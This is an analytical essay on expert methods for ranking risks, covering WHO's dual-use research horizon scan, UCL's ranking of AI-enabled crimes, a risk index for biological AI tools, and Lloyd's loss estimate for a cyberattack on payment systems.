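| 3 | 75 | 70 | 90 | 85 |
| 4 | 65 | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| 5 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 70 |
| Average | 70 | 63 | 55 | 68 |

During the discussion, Expert 3 describes recent results that the others had missed, and Expert 5 points out that existing rules already cover most of issue A. Issue B then moves above issue A in the ranking. Expert 4 is barely persuaded, but the experts do not have to agree.

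If each expert's scores for the whole list average 50 with a standard deviation of 20 in both rounds, A's average z-score falls from 1.0 to 0.65 and B's rises from 0.25 to 0.9. If only one of the two can make the final list, the discussion changes the choice from A to B.

The example also shows that z-scores don't measure how dangerous an expert considers the list as a whole. Each expert's z-scores always average zero, so an expert who finds every issue alarming and one who finds them all harmless can have identical z-scores. The method ranks issues relative to one another, so it would produce a list of 15 even if none of them were dangerous.

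Another weakness is that a single score has to cover both how likely an issue is and how much it would matter, as in the World Economic Forum's current survey. Kemp and colleagues considered separate scores for their 2020 scan but decided that the extra work for participants would bring little benefit. They may be right for a scan of ordinary developments, but separate scores would probably be worth the extra work for the misuse of biology, where the worst outcomes are also the least likely.

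### How good is the evidence for the method?

Kemp and colleagues cite early studies in which IDEA performed well against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. They also cite a review that found an older Delphi exercise on the health sector accurate on 14 of 18 issues. The conservation biologist William Sutherland, who took part in the Forum's methodology workshop for 2015, has run yearly scans of his field. Those scans identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before either attracted much public attention.

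This record is respectable, but most of it comes from a different task. A prediction market needs a question with an answer, and no event can show that an issue deserved a score of 70 for impact and plausibility rather than 50. The successes in conservation also don't mean much without a count of the issues that never materialized. Kemp and colleagues themselves suggest pairing future scans with systematic reviews of their accuracy.

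In WHO's companion scan, no issue that fewer than 60% of the experts had heard of reached the shortlist. WHO called this an apparent "systematic bias against novel issues" and noted that Delphi-like methods often miss events with a low probability and a high impact. This is a problem for a method meant to identify issues early, and a bigger one for anyone hoping to use it on catastrophic risks. Experts have little reason to score an issue highly if they haven't heard of it, and two weeks of discussion can't bring back an issue that the first vote removed.

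### The fifteen priorities

CSER's examples of dual-use research that raised concern include the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus and the altered mousepox virus that worried Nick Bostrom in 2002. CSER adds that such problems arise in many disciplines, not only in experiments that give a microbe new abilities.

*Dual-use research of concern guidelines* (Sett, 2024), which advises a network of laboratories that share virus samples, summarises the scan's results. The concerns for the next five years included cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, and platforms for building synthetic genomes. Both give laboratory capabilities to people who have no laboratory of their own. The areas that the experts expected to become riskier in about ten years included computational approaches and deep learning, the type of AI behind today's leading models. Sett also mentions that research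 on diseases with a large effect on society might produce knowledge that somebody could misuse.

Some of the priorities were not technologies, including the lack of a global framework for governing dual-use research and "safety by design", which means looking for possible harms while planning a project. The experts' scores for the missing framework appear to have ranged from about 1 to 99 out of 100. IDEA allows this because it does not require agreement, but a reader who sees the issue on a list of 15 priorities could easily assume that the panel agreed on it.

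The ten-year horizon for AI already looks too long. In September 2026, *Bird Flu Returns as Ebola Persists* (Malone, 2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic had disclosed five cases in which people sought to use its Claude models for research on pathogens or toxins. In the case involving avian influenza, the researchers had hidden where they were connecting from. Specialists disagreed about how serious this was. The virologist Kristian Andersen thought much of the work resembled ordinary virology, and Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity expert at George Mason University, was not surprised that scientists would use workarounds to reach such useful tools. The cases don't show that AI has made an attack easier, but they do show that the question had become a practical one within five years of the scan.

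### The Cambridge scans of 2017 and 2020

Researchers had already used the IDEA procedure in two scans of bioengineering, both published in *eLife*. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) drew on 27 participants from Britain and the United States. Its authors included staff of CSER and of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, with Sutherland as last author. Kemp led the second scan, in 2020, which had 38 participants from six continents.

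| | 2017 bioengineering scan | 2020 bioengineering scan | WHO companion scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts at the start | 27 | 38 | 29 |
| Experts in the final vote | – | 25 | 16 |
| Issues on the long list | – | 83 | 58 |
| Issues on the shortlist | – | 41 | 27 |
| Final issues | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Discussion | – | One-day workshop in Cambridge | Online forum |

The 2020 scan had several safeguards against one person dominating the discussion. At least two "cynics" researched each issue beforehand, and its proposer could not speak until three others had. Sutherland chaired the workshop and allowed about ten minutes per issue.

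The organisers also secretly appointed devil's advocates to counter the bias against unlikely but important events. Two people proposed more speculative issues at the start, and two others argued against the prevailing view at the workshop. Of the nine speculative issues, six reached the shortlist and four reached the final 20, where two ordinary participants would have been expected to supply about one. This is encouraging, but two people are a tiny sample, and they may have been good at spotting issues. Their proposals were also only slightly less familiar than average (68% of participants had heard of them, compared with 70% for all issues). WHO's account of its companion scan, the one with the bias against novelty, does not mention devil's advocates.

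Kemp and colleagues found that 11 of their final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 before the workshop, as had four of the final top five. They concluded that deliberation had changed participants' views. It probably had, but 13 of the 38 participants did not attend, so part of the shift may have come from the change in who voted. This concern is greater for WHO's companion scan, where nearly half the experts had left by the final vote. Recalculating the initial ranking using only the scores of those who stayed would separate the two effects. Even where deliberation did change people's views, the new views were not necessarily more accurate, since a fluent speaker can persuade a group of something false.

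The 2017 and 2020 lists differ a good deal. Kemp and colleagues say this is because they had broadened the definition of bioengineering, half of the participants were new, and the science had advanced. The broader definition accounts for only two of the 20 issues. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the new participants. This matters because a list that depends heavily on who was invited is weak evidence about the world. Having two panels work separately on the same question in the same year would test this much better.

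One entry from 2017 could later be checked. The panel expected "platform technologies to address emerging disease pandemics", which let developers adapt an existing vaccine design to a new disease, to matter in more than ten years. By May 2020, several of the Covid-19 vaccines in trials came from such platforms. The panel had picked the right subject but badly misjudged when it would matter, much as WHO's panel seems to have done with AI.

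Misuse was a minor theme in both *eLife* scans. The 2017 list had an entry on corporate espionage and "biocrime", and another on making illegal drugs with engineered organisms. In 2020 only one of the 20 titles referred to malicious use, of advanced neurochemistry, although the text raised possible misuse under several others, including cloud laboratories and engineered proteins. The press nevertheless presented the scan as being about security. An article titled *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat* (2021) quotes Kemp's more balanced description of the issues as ranging from the "promising to the petrifying". Kemp and colleagues had suggested that later scans might concentrate on a narrower area, such as catastrophic risks, or aim more directly at policy, and WHO's scan of dual-use concerns came close to doing both.

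### Sixteen people and their scores

In a panel of 16, each person's score counts for about 6% of the average, so if one expert raises a score by 40 points, the average rises by 2.5. The same change by one of the 1,105 people who scored risks for the Forum's 2026 report would barely change the average. The choice of participants therefore matters far more in a scan than in a survey, and an adviser who helps choose them can affect the result without scoring anything.

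WHO tried to balance its companion panel by discipline, region and gender. The people who drew up the long list came from all six WHO regions, with equal numbers of men and women. By the final vote, nine of the 16 experts worked in Europe, six in Asia, one in the United States and none in Africa. WHO acknowledged that a larger sample with more people from regions such as Africa would have been preferable. The 2020 bioengineering scan had also lost its participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia by its final vote.

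Organisers who start with people they know also tend to choose the same people again. Rios Rojas, the Thai engineer Wibool Piyawattanametha and the Pakistani biotechnologist Nadia Zahra took part in both the 2020 scan and WHO's companion scan. Both final lists include an item named "Genetically engineered phage therapy", the use of modified viruses to kill bacteria. The two panels were not fully independent, though both may have recognised the same promising treatment. Cremer and Kemp's objection to narrow groups applies to these panels too, but less strongly than to the estimates of a few philosophers.

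Even so, 16 people who have read up on an issue are more likely to notice a new risk than a thousand survey respondents who have not. Most of the Forum's respondents couldn't have proposed a cloud laboratory as a risk.

### Publishing a list of dangerous ideas

In a scan of misuse, unlike a scan of conservation problems, the details that let readers judge whether a threat is realistic may also help someone carry it out.

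Kemp and colleagues dealt with this in the 2020 bioengineering scan by releasing every participant's score sheet without names, but giving each issue only a paragraph. The paragraph on neurochemistry describes what a government might want, such as a more submissive population, and warns that police use of neurochemicals could erode the treaty against chemical weapons, but it names no substance or method. Leaving those out seems right, but it means outsiders can't tell a serious possibility from a far-fetched one and have to trust that the few participants who researched the issue could.

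Journals face the same problem whenever they publish a paper on a dangerous microbe. In September 2025, WHO brought together publishers and editors to discuss it. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* describes the journals' existing safeguards, which include author declarations, expert review and ways to refer difficult cases to someone more senior. The participants also discussed obstacles, including differing definitions of dual-use research and researchers' limited awareness of the issue.

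### What WHO did next

WHO was already preparing guidance when the scan came out. It summarised its consultations in *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022) and launched the finished document, *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), on 13 September 2022. According to *Public health round-up*, it was the first global technical and normative framework of its kind. It contains checklists for seven groups, including governments, scientists, funders and journal editors, as well as worked scenarios on subjects such as DNA synthesis and gene drives, and a box on foresight methods. WHO calls it a starting point that countries will need to adapt.

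The scan more likely supported an existing WHO decision to produce a global framework than prompted it. The scan's experts had named the lack of such a framework as a priority, and WHO produced one 11 months later. But earlier WHO consultations had identified the same gap, and several of the expert groups behind the framework worked between May and September 2021, before the scan was published. The clearest connection between the scan and the framework is through staff, since Ross directed the work on the framework and Rajatonirina coordinated it. Malcolm Dando, who took part in both *eLife* scans, and Koblentz each sat on several of the expert groups.

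The framework uses "misuse" more broadly than most catastrophic-risk researchers do. Its foreword refers to "inadvertent and deliberate misuse", so the term covers mistakes as well as attacks. This is convenient for laboratory managers, because many precautions help with both. It also means a country could report good progress on the framework by improving laboratory safety while doing little about people who intend harm.

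In April 2023 WHO gave contractors three weeks to bid for another scan, which would cover dual-use research across the health of people, animals and the environment (WHO's *Foresight process Horizon scan exercise for dual-use research in One Health context*, 2023). The publications featured on WHO's foresight page, *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research*, do not include such a scan. They do include reports from a new advisory group on dual-use research, which met four times between April 2024 and January 2025, and from a trial of the framework in Uganda.

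Since then, WHO has worked mainly on getting people to use the guidance. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher who had helped write the framework, told Science|Business that scientists, universities, funders and journals had little incentive to look for ways others might misuse research. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research*, dated 5 February 2026, still describes limited awareness as a problem, along with science that moves faster than regulation. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, has promoted WHO's online course.

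Malone reports that WHO launched the Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool in September 2026. Countries and institutions use it to assess how well they govern risky research, and it gives them risk scores and suggested actions. These scores cover a country's own rules and capacities, which its officials can check and change, whereas the 2021 panel had to score technologies, some of which barely existed.

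## Ranking AI-enabled crimes and biological tools by several criteria

The experts in WHO's scan gave each issue a single score covering both impact and plausibility. In multi-criteria ranking, people score every item on each criterion separately, and the organisers then combine the scores by a stated rule.

It makes sense to score misuse on more than likelihood and damage because, unlike a natural disaster, it depends on a person choosing to do harm. A fraudster, for example, weighs the likely takings against the effort and will try something else if the first scheme becomes too difficult. Useful criteria therefore include how much harm the misuse would do, how feasible it is, what the offender would gain and how hard it would be to prevent. Scoring these separately also helps whoever has to respond. A very harmful crime that is easy to prevent mostly needs money and attention, while one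 that nobody knows how to prevent may need research first.

### The London workshop on future crime

A University College London (UCL) team led by Lewis Griffin put these four questions to a workshop in February 2019 and published the results in the journal *Crime Science* in August 2020. UCL's press release, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), described the study as the first in a series that would help policymakers act before new kinds of crime became established.

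The team first collected examples of AI and crime from academic papers and the news, and from fiction and popular culture, which it treated as a sign of public anxieties. It then invited 31 people for two days: 14 academics, seven people from companies and ten from the public sector, including the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. Most were based in Britain. The academics worked at UCL, Bristol and Sheffield, in fields such as crime science and computer science, so researchers from the existential-risk institutes apparently had no part in the scoring.

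The participants looked up to 15 years ahead and could include acts that were still legal, since the law might change. Working in groups of four to six, they alone set the scores. They also added crimes to the list that the organisers had prepared, though the organisers still had most of the influence over what was on it.

The team defined the four criteria as follows:

- Harm meant damage to victims or to society, including terror.
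- Criminal profit meant how far the offender would achieve the aim of the crime, whether that was money, terror or the ruin of a reputation.
- Achievability meant how feasible the crime would be, given the technology, data and engineering it needed.
- Defeatability meant how hard the crime would be to stop. Despite the name, a high score went to crimes that were difficult to defeat.

Each group judged harm as if the crime had succeeded. In principle, this kept doubts about likelihood out of the harm scores. The World Economic Forum's current survey does not make this separation.

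The groups ranked the crimes by placing sticky notes, one per crime, on a grid rather than by writing down numbers. Each criterion had its own grid of 16 squares, arranged in seven columns that held 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 notes, with the mildest crimes on the left and the worst on the right. This procedure is a simple form of Q-sorting, a technique from psychology. It makes people decide which items are extreme and spares them many unreliable comparisons in the middle. It also prevented groups from calling every crime extremely harmful, because the last column held only one note. However, the grid, like the z-scores in WHO's scan, shows only how the crimes compare with one another.

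### Four scores, one list

The team scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same and averaged the results of the six groups. It standardised the scores within each criterion and then combined the four:

severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum represents the crime's chance of success and the second its impact. The smaller of the two is the final score, so a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and damaging. Within each sum, however, a high score can make up for a low one. Attacks with driverless vehicles scored low for defeatability because the participants thought that ordinary barriers and traffic restrictions would stop most of them. The participants also thought these attacks highly achievable and harmful, so the crime still ranked in the top group. An attempt to crash financial markets with AI trading scored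 high for harm and profit but ranked in the middle because the participants doubted that anyone could do it.

| Group | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation (first overall), driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, AI-written fake news |
| Medium | Military robots, fraudulent "AI" products, data poisoning, learning-based cyberattacks, attack drones, shutting people out of online services, tricking face recognition, market manipulation |
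| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms, burglar robots, evading AI detection, fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking, forgery of art or music (last overall) |

(The team counted 18 crimes in its results but described these 20.)

The formula inflates the scores of terrorist attacks. The second sum counts terror as both harm and profit, because terror is what the terrorist wants. For fraud, it counts the victim's loss as harm and the criminal's gain, which may be smaller, as profit. This may have helped put driverless vehicles in the top group. The team admitted that the profits from terrorism and embezzlement are not really comparable. It was also unsure how to weight the criteria, and called its final measure "only broadly indicative".

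### How the choice of rule changes the winner

The small example below, which uses invented numbers, shows why that caution about weights is justified. Three threats have scores from 0 to 10, and a higher score is always worse.

| Threat | Harm | Feasibility | Offender's gain | Difficulty of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, each threat's score is its simple average. A gets 6.75, B gets 6.5 and C gets 6, so A comes first.

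If the organisers think harm matters twice as much as each of the other three criteria, they would give it a weight of 40% and the others 20% each. A's score is then 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × (10 + 9 + 3) = 6.4, and B's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × (2 + 6 + 8) = 7.2. C stays at 6, so B comes first. If the other three criteria share the remainder equally, B overtakes A once harm's weight exceeds two sevenths, or about 29%. Under equal weights, harm's weight is 25%, and few people could say which of those two figures reflects their values.

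A minimum-threshold rule gives a third result. Suppose a threat must score at least 5 on every criterion to count as a priority. Threat A fails because it is easy to prevent, and threat B fails because it is barely feasible. Only threat C qualifies, although it ranked last under both sets of weights.

All three rules are defensible. Equal weights suit someone who has no view on what matters most. A heavy weight on harm suits someone who fears a single irreversible disaster, and a threshold suits a police force that doesn't want to spend money on implausible crimes. But choosing between them is a value judgement that the experts who supplied the scores may never have discussed.

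The UCL formula applied to the same numbers gives 13 for A, 12 for C and 10 for B. (The team used standardised scores, but the principle is the same.) B combines enormous harm with low feasibility, like most dangers that existential-risk researchers study. It would rank last even if its harm were a hundred times greater, because its low score for success limits the result. This is a reasonable way to rank crimes for a police force, but it would be a poor way to rank engineered pandemics, where a small chance may deserve more attention than a common fraud.

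### The crime ranking seven years on

By 2026, about half of the 15-year period the workshop considered had passed, and ranking impersonation first looked right. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with apparent colleagues who were all deepfakes (convincing AI imitations). The UCL team had expected interactive impersonation to follow the scripted kind. It was less accurate about the victims, because it thought impersonators after money would find individuals easier to rob than institutions. For that reason, profit was the weakest of the crime's four scores.

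Tailored phishing, which sends each victim a deceptive message written for them, also deserved its place near the top. Chatbots now write such messages fluently and very cheaply in most major languages.

Learning-based cyberattacks are in the middle group, which now looks too low. The participants considered them harmful and profitable but were less certain that anyone could carry them out. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to conduct most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which removes much of the doubt that such attacks are achievable. Since their impact scores were already high, the same formula would probably put them in the top group today.

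Better AI does not raise every crime's ranking. Fake reviews are far easier to produce than they were in 2019, but the participants ranked them low because a single campaign does little damage and earns little money. If the impact sum was the smaller of the two, as this explanation suggests, making fake reviews easier to produce does not change their final score.

Attacks with driverless vehicles are harder to judge. Robotaxis carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and nobody seems to have used one in a terrorist attack. This is only weak evidence that the workshop's ranking was too high, because the ranking covers the period up to 2034.

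The largest gap in the list is that it has no entry for sexual images of real people made without their consent, now one of the most common abuses of image generators. Such images might have ranked low anyway. The participants gave AI-assisted stalking a low score for harm, which the team explained was because stalking targets one person at a time, not because it does little damage. The participants were most worried about crimes that spread across society. The harm criterion made little allowance for the fact that crimes against individuals can also become a problem for society if enough people commit them.

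News also had some influence. During the two days, a story broke about an AI text generator that its makers considered too dangerous to release, and the team cited it to support the high achievability score for AI-written fake news. The participants were right that such fake news was highly achievable. But nobody can check the whole ranking against crime figures, because police statistics have rarely recorded whether an offender used AI.

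### An index of biological AI tools

The *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* scores individual pieces of software rather than categories like "tailored phishing", which are too broad for a regulator to attach a rule to. Toby Webster and five co-authors published it in September 2025 for RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank on extreme risks. Unlike in the UCL study, specialists in catastrophic risk therefore helped to draw up the list, set the scores and write the text.

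The tools are AI systems trained on biological data that make predictions or propose designs, for example to help scientists develop vaccines. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, described the method. She and her co-authors defined eight categories of tool, found 1,131 tools and chose 57 advanced ones to score. They rated each on two dimensions. One was its "misuse-relevant capabilities", meaning how far its functions could serve someone who wanted to do harm. The other was its maturity and availability, meaning how developed it was and how easily people could get hold of it. They combined the two into a composite score and sorted the tools into bands, which RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* explains in terms of colours:

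| Band | What it means | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | High concern, action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Consider action after a case-by-case assessment | 15 | 26% |
| The rest | No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

A Red label means that officials should examine a tool, not that an attack with it is likely. The two dimensions correspond roughly to harm and feasibility in the UCL study, and neither covers what an attacker would gain or how well defences would work. An older American framework did cover defences. According to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, the Department of Defense and other agencies asked the US National Academies in 2016 for a way to assess synthetic biology. The resulting framework had four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable it is as a weapon, what it requires of the people involved and how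 far others could limit the damage.

Leaving factors out makes assessments more practical. Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that a high-quality assessment should draw on knowledge of possible attackers, their abilities and motives, and the obstacles they face. Many developers lack the expertise and money for that. Someone who knows the software can assess its functions and availability much more easily, which saves considerable work across 57 tools.

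Availability is one of the criteria because an open release is nearly irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers it learns in training), anyone with enough skill and computing power can run it, change it and remove its safeguards. Few biological tools have safeguards. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports safeguards for 95% of the leading large language models in its data but only 1.4% of the other biological models.

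### Reading the 23%

The index's headline result is that nearly one in four tools needs action. This share cannot be generalized to biological AI as a whole, because Webster and colleagues scored advanced tools, not a random sample. It also depends heavily on which tools are counted. The 13 Red tools are about 1% of the 1,131 that they found, although that figure is misleading too, because they did not score the other 1,074.

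A second result is that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. With so few tools, one more or one fewer would change the figure by nearly eight percentage points. The scoring also makes this result more likely, because availability counts towards the composite score, so if two tools have equal capabilities, the open one is more likely to be Red. The finding is useful for showing how many worrying tools can no longer be withdrawn. It is much weaker evidence that dangerous tools tend to be open, and comparing openness across tools with the same capability score would be a better test.

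The composite score cannot be checked against past attacks because no record of them exists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which sorts biological AI by capability, accessibility and possible consequences, is more explicit about this limit. It presents its tiers as a heuristic for coordinating governance, not a validated scoring system, and adds that the same capability can support routine medical research or serious misuse, depending on the context.

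Outsiders can't check individual scores either, because the index does not name the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpreted this, probably correctly, as a deliberate precaution. Without the names, they had to build a substitute list from Epoch AI's data for their short hackathon project on how Britain and the United States govern protein-engineering tools, and they acknowledged that the list left out influential tools. Kemp and colleagues had faced a similar trade-off between caution and openness in their 2020 scan, though they could name the items.

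RAND plans to replace the one-off index with an observatory that keeps tracking new tools. The public would see summaries, and trusted government users would see detailed assessments. This would give officials the tool names they need while keeping those names from would-be attackers, but it would do little to help independent researchers check the scores. Developers would also get a calculator for scoring their own tools, though RAND does not intend it as a safety certificate.

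### The 2018 report and who used it

Both rankings followed *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report that Cambridge says came from structured expert elicitation. Miles Brundage, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge led its 26 authors. The others included SJ Beard and Haydn Belfield, also of the Cambridge centre, Roman Yampolskiy, and people from OpenAI and a digital-rights group. They looked about five years ahead and divided the threats into digital, physical and political security. They argued that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks, for example by making them harder to trace.

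The earlier papers did not score or rank the threats, so later reports could reuse their categories, arguments or recommendations but not a ranking. This makes the papers' influence difficult to trace. A citation shows only that someone knew of a paper, not that they adopted its categories, method or results. The best evidence of adoption is a feature of the later report that would probably have looked different without the paper.

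The UCL team cited the 2018 report as a useful overview, along with a literature review and a set of fictional scenarios. Some of the team's threats also appear in the report, including personalised phishing, drone attacks and fake video. The team may have taken some of these from the report, but it drew up its categories from its own search, in which the report was one source among many, and it added scoring, which the report lacked.

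Europol and UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* with the security company Trend Micro in November 2020. Its title resembles that of the 2018 report, and it includes a case study on deepfakes, which ranked first in the UCL workshop's results, published three months earlier. Neither resemblance is strong evidence that Europol and its partners drew on the earlier work. "Malicious use" is an ordinary phrase in computer security, deepfakes were already the best-known example of AI in crime, and Europol and Trend Micro had their own sources on what criminals were doing. The 2018 report probably helped make the subject respectable for such organizations, but it is hard to identify a passage that depended on it.

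The evidence of the UCL ranking's influence is largely publicity. *AI enabled future crime* (2020), from the British policing think tank the Police Foundation, reported the findings a month after they were published and mentioned an accompanying policy briefing. This brought the ranking to people who could use it, but it does not show that any police force changed its priorities.

The biological index is much newer, but there is better evidence that it has been used. Some of this evidence consists only of citations. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous requests about biology, lists the index among its references, as does an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

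The next full edition of that assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which is written for governments, went further and adopted the index's results. It states that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of these were fully open source, the same figures as in the index. The sentence gives the percentages without the number of tools behind them, so an official could easily think the second figure rests on hundreds of cases instead of 13.

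Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, Carter and Butchello called the index's rubric a "helpful starting point" and adapted its eight categories into guidance for developers, leaving out the composite score and the colours. In their scheme, developers assign a tool to one of four risk levels based on its misuse-relevant capabilities and other factors, such as whether it works across many kinds of organism and whether its training used new experimental data. The level determines who may use the tool. Anyone may download a level 1 tool. At level 4, only verified users with a specific project may have the full model, while verified users with a more general reason may use it through an online service that the developer can monitor.

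This is the clearest case of a ranking method leading to practical advice, though not an independent one. Four of the index's six authors took part in the project, and two of them, Webster and Cassidy Nelson, gave substantive feedback on the report.

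## Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies: loss estimates for a cyberattack

The scores for crimes and biological tools have no units, so nobody can compare them with the cost of prevention. Insurers need estimates in money. In October 2023 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors sell insurance, estimated that a major cyberattack on payment systems would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Lloyd's worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on this and eight other scenarios, including geopolitical conflict and extreme weather that causes food and water shortages (Lloyd's, 2023).

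### Two centres in Cambridge

The Centre for Risk Studies is part of Cambridge's business school. According to the University of Cambridge's *Developing cyber risk management for Lloyd's of London*, it began in 2009, soon after the financial crisis, to help corporations manage failures that spread through whole systems. Its director, Daniel Ralph, also advises the World Economic Forum on its risk report. The similarly named Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a separate centre within the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which CSER helped to found in 2023, according to CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023).

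Both centres study rare disasters, but the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies mainly serves company risk managers, government policymakers and others who make decisions about such risks. It therefore concentrates on events that a company or government could expect to survive. Lloyd's names only this centre as its partner in the scenarios.

### From an attack to lost output

The centre's researchers begin with a scenario about an event that is "extreme but plausible", so severe that it might happen only once in a century. For the cyber scenario, they chose an attack on the software that financial firms use to confirm transactions.

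Lloyd's *Illuminating cyber crime* describes an attack in which criminals hide malicious code in a routine software update, which reaches tens of thousands of networks within seconds. Over the next days and weeks, customers can't pay for goods, banks can't clear payments and lending between banks stops. The attackers also scramble data and divert money to their own accounts, and the theft may stay hidden for months. Lost confidence and tighter regulation then add costs for years.

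The researchers set three levels of severity based on what the attack damages. At the "major" level, important systems stop working. At the "severe" level, ransomware that copies itself also exposes confidential data. At the "extreme" level, the attack also corrupts transaction records and their backups, so people can no longer trust the record of who paid whom.

For each level, the economic model compares gross domestic product (GDP) after the attack with a forecast of GDP without it, and adds up the difference over five years:

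loss = (baseline GDP₁ − GDP₁ after attack) + … + (baseline GDP₅ − GDP₅ after attack)

In an invented example, an economy would have produced 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108 over the five years, but the attack cuts the first two figures to 97 and 101. The loss is 3 + 1 = 4, or about 0.8% of the expected total of 520. Lloyd's expects a similar pattern, with a severe shock in the first year and full recovery by the third.

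Countries that depend heavily on online shopping and financial services lose more. Averaged across the three levels, the United States loses $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion.

### The expected loss

The last step is to give each level a probability.

| Severity | Probability | Loss over five years | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion | $73 billion |
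| Severe | 0.50% | about $9 trillion | about $46 billion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion | $19 billion |
| Any of the three | 3.94% | $3.5 trillion on average | $138 billion |

Lloyd's press release gives no loss for the severe level, but the other figures imply about $9 trillion. Lloyd's rounds the expected loss to $140 billion. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* puts the lowest loss at $2.3 trillion, which makes little difference to the total.

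The $3.5 trillion that made the headlines is the average loss if an attack happens. The expected loss is about a twenty-fifth of that, because Lloyd's thinks an attack is unlikely. The expected loss is the starting point for deciding how much to spend on prevention, but judging whether a bank could survive an attack requires the larger figures.

The probabilities are hard to interpret because the period they cover is unclear. Lloyd's says that they cover the next five years, but it also describes the major attack as a 1-in-30-year event. A 1-in-30 chance each year would add up to about 16% over five years, not the 3.32% that Lloyd's gives. If 3.32% is the five-year probability, the major attack is closer to a 1-in-150-year event. The glossary on Lloyd's methodology page also defines the expected loss over five years but gives "average annual loss" as another name for it.

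Insurers normally use "1 in 200 years" to mean a 0.5% chance each year, so the percentages may well be annual. If so, the chance of at least one such attack in five years would be about 18% instead of 4%, and the expected loss over the period would be nearly $700 billion, about five times as high. This ambiguity undermines the estimate's main advantage over a survey score, which is its precision.

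### How much evidence is behind the numbers?

No attack has reached even the lowest severity level. The researchers based the probabilities and losses on past attacks and a review of publications. Their examples include WannaCry, which hit more than 200,000 computers in over 100 countries in 2017, and NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage the same year. The loss in the major scenario is about 220 times the damage from NotPetya, although the comparison is rough because lost GDP and damage are different measures.

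The loss estimates are probably better than the probability estimates. Shops that can't take payments lose business whether the cause is a criminal or a faulty update, so accidents provide some evidence about the cost of an attack. In July 2024, for example, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The update spread by the same route as the code in the Lloyd's scenario, but most affected firms recovered within days or weeks.

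Accidents provide much less evidence about how often people will attack on purpose. Attackers choose their targets, learn from failed attempts and respond to new defences, so a frequency taken from the past can go out of date quickly. Lloyd's made one adjustment for motives, slightly lowering the overall probability of small attacks after noticing fewer Russian cyberattacks outside Ukraine following the invasion. But it warned that a major power losing a conventional war might become more likely to launch a very large cyberattack.

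The expected loss depends heavily on these judgements. If the probability of the extreme attack were 1.2%, ten times what Lloyd's assumed, its contribution would rise from $19 billion to $192 billion and the total expected loss would more than double. Nobody has enough data to rule that out. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* notes that the British government had also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely, but "unlikely" could describe a probability of 4% or 18%.

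The probabilities also date from 2023. Lloyd's argued that an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated, because most payment firms run their own software and keep sensitive data in separate systems. This was a good reason for a low probability when few groups had the necessary skills, but it is weaker now that AI can do much of the skilled work, as it did in the spying campaign Anthropic reported in 2025. Defenders have the same tools, so the probability has not necessarily risen, but the old estimate needs revision.

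### Why insurers work this way

An insurer can usually cover the losses from a cyberattack on one customer, but an attack that hits thousands of customers at once is a danger to it. Suppose an insurer's only claims came from such an attack, which would cost it $2 billion once in 200 years. Its average loss would be $10 million a year, but it would have to pay the full $2 billion in the year of the attack. Regulators therefore require insurers to hold enough capital for very bad years, and European and British rules set the standard at a 1-in-200-year loss.

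Insurers can estimate losses from fires and storms using long records of claims. When the Centre for Risk Studies began its work on cyber insurance, there were almost no cyber claims to study and no earlier models to copy. A scenario gave insurers a specific event to check their policies against. Lloyd's values scenarios more for helping people think about plausible futures than for accurate prediction, which is sensible because the loss estimates are so uncertain.

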